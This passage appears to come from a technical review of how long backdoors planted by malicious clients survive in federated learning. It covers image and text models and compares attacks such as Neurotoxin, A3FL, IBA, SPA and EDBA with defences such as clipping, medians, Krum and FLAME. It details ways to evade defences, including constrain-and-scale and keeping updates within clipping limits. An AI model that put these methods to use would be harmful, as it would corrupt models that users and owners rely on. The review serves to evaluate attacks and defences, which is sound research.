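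Liu, Man and colleagues (2024), in *Act in Collusion*, describe the same kind of conflict on traffic signs. Three malicious clients had different triggers and target labels, and when one backdoor became effective, the success rate of an earlier one often dropped sharply. The researchers compared the malicious updates to the network's final layer and found that they pointed in slightly opposing directions, with cosine similarities between −0.04 and −0.17. (A value of 1 means the same direction and −1 means exact opposites.)

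In their main experiments, they attacked every other round, beginning in round 202, to limit interference between malicious updates. The first client attacked in three rounds. A gap between attacks can help an attacker by separating conflicting updates, but it also gives benign clients time to overwrite the backdoor.

### Single-shot and continuous attacks compared directly

In *PerDoor*, Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos (2022) compared a single-shot attack, a continuous attack and their own method, which alters only weights that change little during training and matter little to the main task. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, one of them malicious, and tracked the backdoors for 5,000 rounds. Their method's average ASR was 10.5 times that of the single-shot attack and 6.4 times that of the continuous attack.

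Dividing the two ratios suggests that the continuous attack's average ASR was about 1.6 times the single-shot attack's. This is only weak evidence that the continuous backdoor lasted longer. An ASR cannot exceed 100%, so the averages were at most 9.5% for the single-shot attack and 15.6% for the continuous one. Both backdoors were therefore weak or absent for most of the 5,000 rounds.

An average is also a poor measure of lifespan. A backdoor that works perfectly for 475 rounds and then vanishes averages 9.5% over 5,000 rounds, and so does one that stays at 9.5% throughout. With a 50% threshold, the first lasts 475 rounds and the second has a lifespan of zero.

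The average for the continuous attack may also include rounds during the attack. Alam and colleagues report that the attack's success rate was high in the initial rounds when the server selected the attacker, and fell once the poisoning stopped. If the 5,000 rounds include some of the attack, the higher average is partly due to repeated poisoning.

The attacks differed in other ways. The single-shot attacker waited until the model had nearly converged and submitted one scaled update. The continuous attacker poisoned from the start of training until that same point, by which time the server would have selected it about 30 times. The paper does not specify whether those updates were scaled. Even a reliable difference in survival could therefore come from the amount of poison or its timing.

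Dao and colleagues tested both kinds of attack with the same fixed trigger and plain averaging. Over the last 30 rounds of the window, the single-shot attack had a higher average ASR than the 300-round attack on both CIFAR-10 (99.4% versus 58.2%) and FEMNIST (87.6% versus 65.2%).

These averages do not show which backdoor was more durable, because the researchers do not state when the single-shot attack happened. If it happened at the start of a 300-round window, the backdoor on CIFAR-10 must have stayed almost intact through about 270 rounds of benign training. If it happened near the end, the average mostly measures how well the attack planted the backdoor. The paper gives lifespans for the longer attacks, but it uses only graphs to show how the single-shot backdoors faded.

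The number of scaled updates is uncertain too. According to the paper, all malicious clients take part in the single-shot round. On CIFAR-10, they would fill all ten places and leave no room for benign clients. On FEMNIST, the 355 malicious clients could not fit into a round of 30, so fewer must have taken part.

An attacker who scales updates and repeats the attack over many rounds can produce a very durable backdoor. In Dao and colleagues' two text experiments, the attacker used model replacement for 200 rounds, and the ASR was still above 95% after 200 clean rounds. On Reddit, it fell by less than one percentage point over the last 50 of those clean rounds. Zhang and colleagues varied the attack from 40 to 100 poisoned rounds on Reddit, and their longest-lasting baseline backdoor survived 159 rounds. That backdoor came from only 100 clipped updates. Dao and colleagues' attacker controlled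 a tenth of all clients and, with 100 clients per round, would have submitted about 2,000 scaled updates. Their result shows how durable a backdoor can be under assumptions that favor the attacker, so the difference between the two studies should not be read as the effect of 100 extra poisoned rounds.

Nguyen and colleagues combined scaling and repetition by having eight attackers, each with a separate trigger, take part in every round for 100 rounds and scale their updates by 12.5. Their combined updates had the same weight as one update scaled by 100, so they replaced the global model in every round.

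By the end, the average attack success rate was about 91% on Fashion-MNIST and 90% on MNIST, but only 9% on CIFAR-10, where main-task accuracy was down to 19.7%. When the attackers stopped, the success rates dropped sharply and then gradually recovered, which suggests that the model retained traces of the backdoors. This recovery is difficult to compare with a single-shot attack by one client, because the eight backdoors competed with one another and the attack badly damaged some of the models.

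A fairer comparison would plant the same trigger in copies of the same nearly converged model. One attacker would submit a single update scaled by 100 and the other would submit 100 unscaled updates, so the total weight of the poisoned updates would be equal. Both would finish in the same round, so the attacks would end at the same stage of training. None of the comparisons above meets these conditions, so they do not establish whether a single-shot or a continuous attack leaves the longer-lasting backdoor.

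### Problems with the evaluation protocols

Dao and colleagues argue that much of the literature is difficult to compare because experiments differ in the number of attackers, the share of poisoned data, the learning rates and how unevenly data is distributed among clients. Papers also differ in whether malicious clients all use the same dataset or each have their own. Dao and colleagues found that this choice strongly affects how durable some attacks are, because malicious clients with different data push the model in less consistent directions.

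They also found errors in published code. Many implementations add the trigger after preprocessing an image, although a real attacker would have to add it before. The code for A3FL allows pixel values outside the valid range, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. Neurotoxin's code uses the same poisoned data for training and testing, so its success rates may partly measure memorisation of particular inputs, and the lifespans based on them may not apply to new inputs.

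Many experiments also end before the backdoor stops working. Dao and colleagues continue training for 300 rounds after the attack and report several lifespans of 299 rounds. These are lower limits, as is the figure of more than 1,500 rounds for the rank-2 model. Zhang and colleagues could not determine lifespans for some backdoors based on unusual images because the success rate stayed above the threshold for too long. Averaging these lower limits with completed lifespans would underestimate durability, and two attacks that both last until the end of the experiment may differ greatly in how long they would survive.

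Thresholds also vary. Vuillod and colleagues use 60%, while Dao and colleagues normally use 50%, as do Zhang and colleagues. In sentiment classification, guessing between the two labels would already score about 50%. Zhang and colleagues give the threshold for this task as 75% in their text but 60% in their tables.

When a backdoor recovers, its measured lifespan also depends on whether counting stops when the ASR first drops below the threshold, as in Zhang and colleagues' verbal definition, or at the last round above it, as in their formula. Vuillod and colleagues use a similar formula, whereas Dao and colleagues count the rounds for which the ASR remains above the threshold. These definitions could give very different lifespans for a single-shot backdoor like the one Nguyen and colleagues planted on CIFAR-10. If its ASR fell below 50% within the first 20 rounds before climbing back to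 nearly 70% by round 100, its lifespan would be less than 20 rounds by the verbal definition and at least 100 by the formula.

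## Attacks designed to last

An attacker who cannot poison more rounds can still try to make the backdoor harder to erase. Some methods store the backdoor in weights that benign clients rarely change, or tie it to inputs that are rare in benign clients' data. Others split the trigger among several clients or adapt it to the model. Most of the papers report large gains in durability, but their attack schedules differ widely, and in some the new attack had more poisoned updates than the baseline.

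### Weights that benign clients rarely change

Neurotoxin, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, follows from their argument about a single weight. If a backdoor disappears because benign clients change the weights that hold it, the attacker should use other weights. It cannot see future updates, so it downloads the combined update from the previous round and treats it as a forecast of the next one. The weights that changed most, the top $k$ per cent, form a set $S$ that the attacker leaves alone. At every training step it computes the gradient $g$ on its poisoned data as usual, then sets the entries in $S$ to zero:

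$$\tilde{g}_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \in S \\ g_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The method works only when $k$ is small. Excluding 1% of the weights was enough to produce the longer lifespan on CIFAR-10 described earlier. Excluding many more makes the backdoor difficult to learn, which eventually outweighs the gain in durability.

In the main Reddit experiment, for 40 rounds, one of the ten clients in each round was malicious, and the server clipped every update. For the trigger about people in a place, Neurotoxin's ASR stayed above 50% for 67 rounds after the attack, compared with 11 for the baseline. Neurotoxin's ASR took more than 170 rounds to reach zero, while the baseline's took 24.

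Neurotoxin helped most where benign text interfered most with the backdoor. Shortening the skin-colour trigger from three words to one cut the baseline backdoor's lifespan by more than half. With Neurotoxin, the backdoor lasted 123 rounds with three words, 93 with two and 122 with one.

A test with random noise supports the proposed mechanism. When the server added a little noise to every weight, the baseline's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13 and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41. Zhang and colleagues argue that benign updates already disturb the weights the baseline uses, so added noise affects them less. Benign updates rarely change the weights Neurotoxin uses, so the noise shortened its lifespan by a larger proportion, though its backdoor still lasted about three times as long as the baseline's.

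As the previous section showed, this advantage shrinks when the attack runs for longer. It may also depend on the malicious clients sharing their data, as they did in the original experiments. Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin was less effective when each malicious client had its own dataset. They suggest that the clients then exclude different weights, so the combined backdoor spreads into weights that benign clients change. This explanation would fit a version of Neurotoxin that chooses the weights from each client's own data, but it does not quite match the published method, in which clients selected in the same round would download the same update and exclude the same weights.

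Neurotoxin also showed no benefit when the attacker had few chances to poison. *SPA* compared several attacks on CIFAR-10 with one malicious client among 100, which the server selected about ten times during a 100-round window. At the end of the window, Neurotoxin's ASR was 63.8%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary poisoning. Neurotoxin may plant the backdoor more slowly because it excludes the most active weights, which would matter more with about ten poisoned updates than with the 40 or more that Zhang and colleagues used.

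*Persistent and Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Layerwise Model Poisoning* applies a related idea to whole layers instead of individual weights. According to its abstract, poisoning selected layers lets even a brief attack leave a lasting backdoor on CIFAR-10, EMNIST (handwritten characters) and Reddit. The abstract gives no lifespans to compare with Neurotoxin's.

### Inputs that benign data rarely contain

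*Attack of the Tails* introduced edge-case backdoors, in which the attacker gives the wrong label to inputs that the model rarely receives. Zhang and colleagues used two of these backdoors in their tests. One labels pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck", and the other labels sevens from a collection of Swedish handwritten digits as "1".

Few benign clients hold the unusual images that an edge-case backdoor targets, so few updates train the model to label them correctly. However, the backdoor works only on the kind of unusual input the attacker chose, whereas a pixel-patch trigger can be added to almost any picture.

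Using rare inputs does not guarantee that a backdoor will survive. Dao and colleagues list *Attack of the Tails* among the studies that used a fixed-frequency schedule. Zhang and colleagues cite its results as evidence that even a strong attacker must keep participating to maintain a backdoor. But in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, some edge-case backdoors lasted too long to measure their lifespan.

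The results of Dao and colleagues also depend on the dataset. After their usual 300-round window, the edge-case backdoor lasted far longer than the fixed pixel pattern on FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10 the pixel pattern lasted longer, because the edge-case backdoor barely reached the 50% threshold even during the attack.

One possible reason is that a rare image can still resemble common ones. CIFAR-10 has a class of ordinary aeroplanes, and training on those could make the model more likely to classify an airliner labelled "truck" as an aeroplane. *Chameleon* found this kind of interference when training on ordinary cars weakened a backdoor based on unusual ones. Dao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

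### Splitting the trigger among attackers

In the distributed backdoor of Xie and colleagues, four malicious clients each train on one piece of a pixel pattern. The complete pattern appears only when someone uses the backdoor, yet the model responded to it more reliably than to any single piece, and the response lasted longer.

The best-known durability result comes from the single-shot test on MNIST described earlier, in which every malicious client scaled its update by 100. Fifty rounds after the attack, the distributed backdoor had an ASR of 89%, compared with 21% for the undivided one.

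Besides splitting the trigger, the distributed attack delivered four scaled updates, while the undivided attack delivered one. Xie and colleagues matched the total number of altered pixels to within 4%, but each piece has about a quarter of the trigger's pixels, so the distributed attack must have poisoned roughly four times as many images. A closer comparison would have four clients, in the same four rounds, submit updates trained on the whole trigger. Without that control, the gap between 89% and 21% could come partly or wholly from the additional poisoning.

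Dao and colleagues held the number of trigger pixels constant and found the distributed attack weaker than the undivided one in both single-shot and longer experiments. In the longer attack on CIFAR-10, the distributed attack's ASR peaked at 46.1%, below the threshold for measuring a lifespan. They attribute the weakness to random client selection, which brings in the pieces of the trigger at different times.

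That explanation fits the long attack better than the single-shot one. In the single-shot experiment, all malicious clients were supposed to take part in the same round, so timing could not have separated the pieces. Xie and colleagues had found that scaled updates submitted together can damage the global model, which may better explain that case.

### Training on every combination of pieces

Liu and colleagues extended the distributed attack by using combinations of pieces. With $p$ pieces, the number of possible combinations, excluding the empty one and the complete trigger, is

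$$2^p - 2$$

Four pieces give 14 combinations: four single pieces, six pairs and four triples. Each of 14 malicious clients trains on a different combination. Liu and colleagues argue that the model learns how the pieces relate and so learns a more complete version of the backdoor.

The experiments used model replacement on nearly converged models, with a scaling factor of 100. Ten of the 100 clients participated in each round, and each malicious client submitted one update. The table shows the ASR 120 rounds after both attacks ended.

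| Dataset | Distributed attack | Full-combination attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.64% | 99.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.72% | 79.52% |
| GTSRB | 0.95% | 57.78% |

The newer backdoor's advantage is modest on CIFAR-10 and very large on traffic signs, where the distributed backdoor had disappeared. These figures measure success rates at one moment. On CIFAR-10, both backdoors were still above a 50% threshold after 120 rounds, so the figures do not show how much longer the newer one would have lasted.

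Liu and colleagues equalised the total number of pixels that the two attacks altered. On MNIST, for example, the full-combination attack poisoned three images per batch of 64, and the distributed attack poisoned 21. The average combination has two pieces, so the totals agree: $3 \times 2 \times 14 = 21 \times 1 \times 4 = 84$. The full-combination attack still spread its poison over 14 rounds, while the distributed attack used four.

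To find out how much this mattered, the researchers reran the distributed attack with its original four clients and the same amount of poison, but over 14 rounds. The backdoor lasted longer than in the four-round version. The full-combination attack did better still, so the combinations seem to help, but part of its advantage over the original distributed attack comes from the longer schedule. Using 14 clients with single pieces over 14 rounds gave inconsistent results across the datasets, which suggests adding clients does not reliably help.

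Despite the term "single-shot", the attack also requires 14 of 100 clients, and the server has to select all of them. It performed much worse on both the backdoor and the main task when the data was very unevenly distributed among clients.

### Triggers that adapt to the model

The attacks described so far use a trigger that the attacker chooses in advance. A3FL and IBA instead adjust the trigger to the current global model, so that the model already tends to give the attacker's output before any poisoning takes effect. The malicious clients then train on triggered images to strengthen that tendency.

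A3FL optimises a small patch as its trigger. To prepare for later benign training, it simulates a global model trained to ignore the trigger and looks for a patch that still works on that model. If the simulation is harsher than real benign training, the backdoor should survive. One malicious client creates the patch from its own data and shares it with the other malicious clients.

IBA trains a second neural network, a trigger generator, to alter each image subtly. It also concentrates the poisoning on selected neurons. Dao and colleagues question how practical this is because the malicious clients have to train the generator until it reaches a set success rate, which could make them too slow for a server with a time limit on updates. Both attacks also require the malicious clients to coordinate so that they all use the current trigger.

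Dao and colleagues tested both with plain averaging, under the same 300-round schedule as the fixed pattern, followed by 300 clean rounds. The ASR in the table is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the lifespans use a 50% threshold.

| Trigger | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Lifespan, CIFAR-10 | ASR, FEMNIST | Lifespan, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
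| A3FL | 96.9% | at least 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0% | at least 299 | 97.6% | at least 299 |

IBA did well on both datasets. A3FL was very strong on CIFAR-10 but slightly worse than the fixed pattern on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues write that adaptive triggers are less effective on FEMNIST because small greyscale images leave less room to optimise them. Their figures support this for A3FL but hardly for IBA. Khoa Doan and Kok-Seng Wong co-wrote BackFed and helped develop IBA, so the benchmark is not an independent test of IBA.

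The CIFAR-10 lifespans are hard to interpret because an optimised trigger can reach an ASR of up to 60% before any poisoning, which is above the 50% lifespan threshold. An attack could therefore appear to survive indefinitely even if benign training had erased every change the attacker made. Poisoning raised the ASR to nearly 100%, but a 50% threshold cannot measure how long that increase lasted. A more informative measure for these attacks would be the ASR on the poisoned model minus the ASR of the same trigger on a model trained without attackers.

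The coding error mentioned earlier makes the evidence on A3FL harder to interpret. The original program allowed pixel values from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, which permits a much stronger trigger. Dao and colleagues do not report how far the attack's success rate fell when they corrected the error. A3FL still outlasted their 300 clean rounds on CIFAR-10, so if that test used the corrected program, the error does not explain all its durability.

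Other comparisons may include the error. *SPA* followed the original implementations of the attacks it tested, and A3FL was the only earlier attack whose backdoor lasted about as long as SPA's. In the same study, A3FL reached an ASR of 98.9% on CIFAR-10 after about ten poisoned updates, compared with 67.0% for ordinary poisoning. This gap would fit Vuillod and colleagues' view that A3FL seems durable because it plants its backdoor quickly, not because the backdoor resists overwriting. However, the error may have inflated the gap.

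### Making triggered inputs resemble the target class

Most backdoor attacks train the model only to give triggered images a chosen label. Feature-based attacks also change the features of those images, which are the numbers a neural network computes from an input and uses to assign a class. If a triggered image of a car has nearly the same features as an image of a bird, benign training on birds may also help to preserve the backdoor.

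*Chameleon* applies this idea to the birds and ordinary cars in its experiment on what speeds up forgetting. It uses contrastive learning, a training method that moves the features of some inputs closer together and pushes others apart. The malicious client moves the features of poisoned images towards those of images in the target class and away from those of similar-looking images that have the correct label.

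*Chameleon*'s results vary widely in later comparisons. Dao and colleagues found that, as with Neurotoxin, its effectiveness depends on whether the malicious clients share a dataset. Clients with different data learn different features, so their updates reinforce one another less. In *SPA*'s test with one malicious client and about ten poisoned updates, *Chameleon*'s ASR at the end of the window was 48.8% on CIFAR-10, well below ordinary poisoning, and 96.3% on traffic signs, close to the other attacks. The CIFAR-10 figure measures how well the attack planted the backdoor, so it does not refute the claim that a fully formed one lasts longer.

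*SPA* drops the usual training on the target label and relies on features alone. Let $F_w(x)$ be the features that a model with weights $w$ computes for a batch of images $x$, let $x \oplus \delta$ be the same images with the trigger $\delta$, and let $x_\tau$ be images of the target class. In simplified form, the malicious client looks for weights that minimise

$$d\big(F_w(x \oplus \delta),\, F_w(x_\tau)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(F_w(x),\, F_{G^t}(x)\big)$$

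where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of features. The first term makes triggered images resemble the target class. The second keeps clean images close to where the current global model $G^t$ places them, and here $\lambda$ sets the weight of that goal. The attacker also optimises the trigger, as in A3FL.

In the durability test described earlier, the server would have received about 30 poisoned updates during the 100-round window. The paper reports that *SPA*'s ASR then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds, but the experiment ended 900 rounds after the window closed, so 900 is roughly a lower limit. Of the five earlier attacks in the comparison, all except A3FL faded quickly.

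Another experiment in the paper varied the timing while keeping the amount of poison roughly constant. A single malicious client poisoned either whenever the server selected it during the 100-round window, in ten consecutive rounds at the start of the window, or in ten consecutive rounds at the end. The backdoor remained effective in all three cases until round 3000, so the spacing of the poisoned rounds made little difference for this attack. But because the attack's success rate was always close to 100%, the experiment would not have shown moderate differences in how firmly each schedule had planted the backdoor.

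*SPA* attributes its backdoor's persistence to the resemblance between triggered images and the target class, but the optimised trigger may matter just as much. Removing the trigger optimisation while keeping the feature training lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 68.1%, about the same as ordinary poisoning. These figures come from the end of the attack, so they do not show how each part affects survival. *SPA* also describes its trigger as exploiting a natural weakness of the global model, so some of the measured success may not depend on poisoning, as with A3FL and IBA.

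### Separating the backdoor from the main task

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, start from the opposite principle. (This is not the team behind *Attack of the Tails*.) They argue that benign updates dilute a backdoor because it is too closely tied to the main task. Their attack, EDBA, therefore looks for a trigger that makes the model respond to an image as differently as possible from how it responds to the same image without the trigger. If $f(x)$ is the model's list of class scores for image $x$, the attacker chooses the trigger

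$$T^* = \arg\min_T \sum_x \cos\big(f(x+T),\, f(x)\big)$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. The attacker updates the trigger as the global model changes and trains its local model to link it to the target label.

To test durability, Wang, Wang and colleagues let malicious clients take part in the first 400 rounds on CIFAR-10, then continued with honest clients only. The server used FLAME, a defence that filters out unusual updates and adds noise. EDBA's success rate remained stable for more than 1,000 rounds, while the rates for Neurotoxin and BadNets, an attack with a fixed pixel pattern, gradually declined. Neurotoxin is the more useful benchmark for survival because it reached 94.5% in the paper's general comparison under FLAME, whereas BadNets reached only 9.3%, about the level of chance with ten classes. The attack window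 was four times as long as the one in *SPA*, so the two durability figures are not directly comparable.

Another EDBA experiment used text and far less poisoning. The clients trained a model to rate Yelp reviews, and one malicious client took part every tenth round for 100 rounds, sending about ten poisoned updates. The backdoor's success rate approached 100% after a few of these updates and persisted after the attacker left. However, the trigger consisted of rare words, and benign clients seldom change the weights that represent such words. This could explain much of the backdoor's durability in this experiment, whether or not separating the two tasks also helped.

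EDBA separates the backdoor from normal behaviour and *SPA* blends it in, but these aims are compatible because the two methods compare the triggered image with different things. EDBA makes a triggered image of a dog unlike the original dog, while *SPA* makes it like the target class, for example a bird. A single trigger could do both, and *Chameleon* deliberately combines them. EDBA and *SPA* also both keep adjusting the trigger to the global model, so their similar results may owe more to this than to either theory of why backdoors fade.

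Because EDBA changes the trigger and Neurotoxin restricts the weights, an attacker can use them together. Wang, Wang and colleagues combined them in an attack where malicious clients were active only in the first 200 rounds, and the backdoor was stronger and lasted longer than with Neurotoxin alone. Adding EDBA's trigger to A3FL also made the backdoor form faster and kept its success rate higher in later rounds.

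## Defences that judge one round at a time

The simplest defences use only the updates from the current round. The server can shrink the largest updates, replace the average with a statistic that outliers barely affect, discard updates that look unlike the rest, or add random noise. All of these except adding noise depend on poisoned updates differing visibly from benign ones. A single-shot update that the attacker has scaled up does differ, but the updates in a continuous attack may be no larger than benign ones.

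### How norm clipping works

Norm clipping sets a maximum length $M$ for every update. Sun and colleagues begin with a server that ignores any update longer than $M$. An attacker who knows the limit would never exceed it, so they model the defence as one that shortens long updates:

$$u_i \;\to\; \frac{u_i}{\max\left(1, \|u_i\|/M\right)}$$

Here $\|u_i\|$ is the length of client $i$'s update. An update shorter than $M$ passes unchanged, while a longer one shrinks to length $M$ and keeps its direction.

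Suppose that replacing the global model requires a total shift of length 1 and that the scaling factor is 100. Without clipping, the attacker submits an update of length 100, which averaging divides by 100, so the model moves the full distance. If the server clips updates to length 2, the same submission moves the model by only $2/100 = 0.02$. The attacker then needs at least 50 updates in the same direction, even if the model forgets nothing between them, so a single-shot attack has to become a continuous one.

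Forgetting can prevent an attacker from ever covering the full distance. If benign training removed 2% of the accumulated shift per round, an attacker who poisoned every round would cover 64% of the distance after 50 updates and would never cover all of it. An attacker who poisoned every tenth round would never get past 11%. A backdoor can work before the shift is complete, so falling short of the full distance does not necessarily mean the attack fails.

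The limit in this example does not affect an attacker who never scales its updates. Each update has length 1, and the attacker could double it without exceeding the limit.

An attacker can also train so that its update stays within the limit. Sun and colleagues' attacker does this with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly pulls the local model back to within a set distance of the global one. That distance is $M$ divided by the scaling factor, so the update is still within the limit after scaling. The attacker can then search for the best backdoor the limit allows, instead of training a larger update that the server would shrink.

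### Tests of clipping and noise

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' sevens as ones. Benign clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens, which made the attack harder than in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments.

With one attacker in every round, the researchers compared clipping limits of 3, 5 and 10 on the norm of each update. In most rounds, 90% of benign updates had norms below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. The scaling factor was about 30, so a limit of 3 let the attacker move the global model by at most 0.1 per round. Clipping can therefore stop even a continuous attack if the limit is tight and benign data contradicts the backdoor.

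The attack was also much weaker when it was less frequent, with 0.33% of clients malicious instead of 3.3%. This held under both fixed-frequency and random selection, with no clipping and with a clipping limit of 10.

After clipping, the researchers added a little Gaussian noise to every weight. This resembles differential privacy, a formal method of hiding any one client's contribution, but uses less noise than a meaningful privacy guarantee usually requires. With a clipping limit of 5, the noise weakened the attack further without much harm to the main task. The amount of noise is uncertain because the paper gives 0.025 as the variance in its text but as the standard deviation in a figure. A variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.16.

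Noise works differently from clipping. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$ for each weight, it raises the attacker's loss on average by about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the Hessian trace of the backdoor loss. With the traces that Zhang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, noise of $\sigma = 0.01$ would add about 0.12 to the loss of the ordinary backdoor and 0.03 to that of Neurotoxin's. The server adds noise in every round, so it can go on damaging a backdoor after the attacker has left. This fits the shorter lifespans that Zhang and colleagues found on Reddit when they added noise.

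*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment and confirmed that clipping limits of 3 and 5 left main-task accuracy at around 90%. Combining a limit of 5 with noise reduced the backdoor's accuracy to 16%. Clipping alone was less effective on Reddit comments, where three backdoors still had success rates of 60% to 70% under a limit of 10, so a limit that suits one model may be far too loose for another.

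Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and noise on word prediction with 1,000 clients in a round. Their attacker scaled its updates exactly to the clipping limit, and the researchers measured the backdoor after that one round. The attack remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 50 clients (5%). An attacker with that many clients can submit its aligned updates in one round instead of spreading them over many.

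The numbers are plausible. The "pasta from Astoria is delicious" backdoor needed to shift the global model by about 0.67, and 50 updates clipped to length 15 could shift it by 0.75 if the server moved the model all the way to the average.

Clipping hindered this attack more than noise did. The backdoor still had 25% accuracy at a noise level of 0.1. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. Success varied between trigger sentences, and the researchers left five of the ten out of one comparison because the models backdoored with those five exceeded the limit of 15.

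These results are mixed partly because the attacks had different targets. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes backdoors on common inputs, such as ordinary sevens or green cars, from those on rare inputs, such as European-style sevens or Southwest Airlines planes. On common inputs, one client could plant a backdoor in a single round by scaling its update by 30 on digits or 100 on CIFAR-10. Limiting update size to 4 on digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 stopped this attack, even when the attacker adapted to the limits with projected gradient descent, Neurotoxin or a simulation of future training rounds.

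The researchers also tested a client that poisoned every round. Without clipping, its success rate stayed above 95% on digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10. A clipping limit of 5 again stopped the attack on CIFAR-10. On digits, the researchers used a limit of 1 to stop it, whereas a limit of 4 had stopped the single-shot attack.

Clipping was of limited use against backdoors on rare inputs, because few benign updates correct the model's behaviour on them. Wang and colleagues had already found the same weakness with edge-case backdoors, using one attack every ten rounds. Their white-box attacker got past all five defences they tested, including clipping and noise, by tuning the length of its updates. They suggest that the attacker can still build the backdoor gradually over a series of attacks.

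### Medians, geometric medians and Krum

Robust averaging replaces the mean with a calculation that a few extreme values cannot dominate. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the clients' changes to each weight. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest changes to each weight and averages the rest.

In the earlier example, the attacker wants to raise one weight by 0.08. Nine benign clients submit changes of −0.04, −0.03 and so on up to 0.04, and the server learning rate is 0.1. The table shows how far the weight moves.

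| Attacker's submitted change | Movement under the mean | Movement under the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (unscaled) | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| 8.00 (scaled by 100) | 0.0800 | 0.0005 |

Scaling doesn't help the attacker under the median, because the update is the highest value whether it is 0.08 or 8.00. But the median reduces the effect of the unscaled update by less than half. An attacker who can return in many rounds may still accumulate these small movements.

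The geometric median treats each complete update as a point and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$v = \arg\min_v \sum_{i \in S_t} \|u_i - v\|$$

RFA computes an approximate geometric median, the point that minimises the weighted sum of distances to the clients' updates. Minimising the squared distances would give the ordinary average, which a distant update can shift a long way. With unsquared distances, a distant update has no more influence than a near one of the same weight. RFA can tolerate outliers that hold less than half of the total weight.

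Xie and colleagues tested RFA only under their continuous attack, A-M, because scaling makes the single-shot attack easier to detect. On Tiny-ImageNet, the undivided trigger failed for at least 80 rounds under RFA, while the distributed trigger succeeded. The distributed attack also worked faster on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of loan records. Its updates were closer to the geometric median on all four datasets, so RFA gave them more weight. The attackers took part in every round, so the experiment was a demanding test of RFA but provides little evidence about occasional poisoning.

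Krum selects one update instead of combining them. It assumes that at most $f$ of the $m$ updates are malicious. For each update, it adds up the distances to the $m-f-2$ nearest others, then chooses the update with the smallest total. With ten clients and $f=2$, each total covers six neighbours. Multi-Krum, a variant, averages several updates with the smallest totals.

Krum should reject a single scaled update, because it would be far from all the others. But the model Krum selects becomes the next global model, so a selected backdoored model fully replaces the global model in one round, without scaling and without the dilution that makes unscaled poisoning slow. Bagdasaryan and colleagues exploited this by submitting backdoored models close to the current global one. In a test with 1,000 participants, the benign updates were widely scattered, and an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction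 of the clients had a high probability of selection.

### FLAME, DeepSight and disguised updates

Filters are meant to remove malicious updates before the server averages the rest. FLAME groups updates by direction and discards those that look like outliers. It then clips the remaining updates to their median length, which removes the extra length of any scaled update that passed the first step, and adds noise. DeepSight inspects the submitted models for signs of a well-trained backdoor, groups similar ones and excludes suspicious groups.

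An attacker who knows what the server checks can train against it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call their method constrain-and-scale. It minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the error on the clean and backdoored data, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measures how abnormal the model looks to the server. A lower $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on avoiding detection. If the server checks only the update's length, the attacker can train normally and then scale up to the permitted limit.

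Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, describe this trade-off using the distance between the expected benign and malicious updates:

$$\delta = \left\|\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{benign}}] - \mathbb{E}[u_{\text{malicious}}]\right\|$$

They argue that filters and robust averages work better as $\delta$ grows, because large deviations are either easier to detect or capped by the limit on a client's influence. But any such defence that still lets the model learn must accept some small deviations, which a careful attacker can exploit.

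Scaling increases $\delta$, while spreading an attack over many rounds can keep $\delta$ small. The theory does not predict how many small updates it takes to implant a backdoor or how long the backdoor lasts.

### The same defences against short and long attacks

Dao and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing the same fixed pixel pattern under both schedules. The table gives the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack window, then the lifespan after the long attack at a 50% threshold.

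| Defence | Single shot, CIFAR-10 | Long attack, CIFAR-10 | Lifespan, CIFAR-10 | Single shot, FEMNIST | Long attack, FEMNIST | Lifespan, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% | 263 | 87.6% | 65.2% | 48 |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% | 127 | 0.5% | 66.9% | 51 |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 6 | 0.7% | 26.4% | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 20 | 0.5% | 85.6% | 49 |
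| RFA | 23.3% | 81.0% | 70 | 0.5% | 99.4% | 156 |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 0 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0% | 11.3% | 97 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0 |

Clipping and the trimmed mean almost eliminated the single-shot backdoor on both datasets but did little against the long attack. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the low share of poisoned data in the long attack, which makes malicious updates differ only subtly from benign ones.

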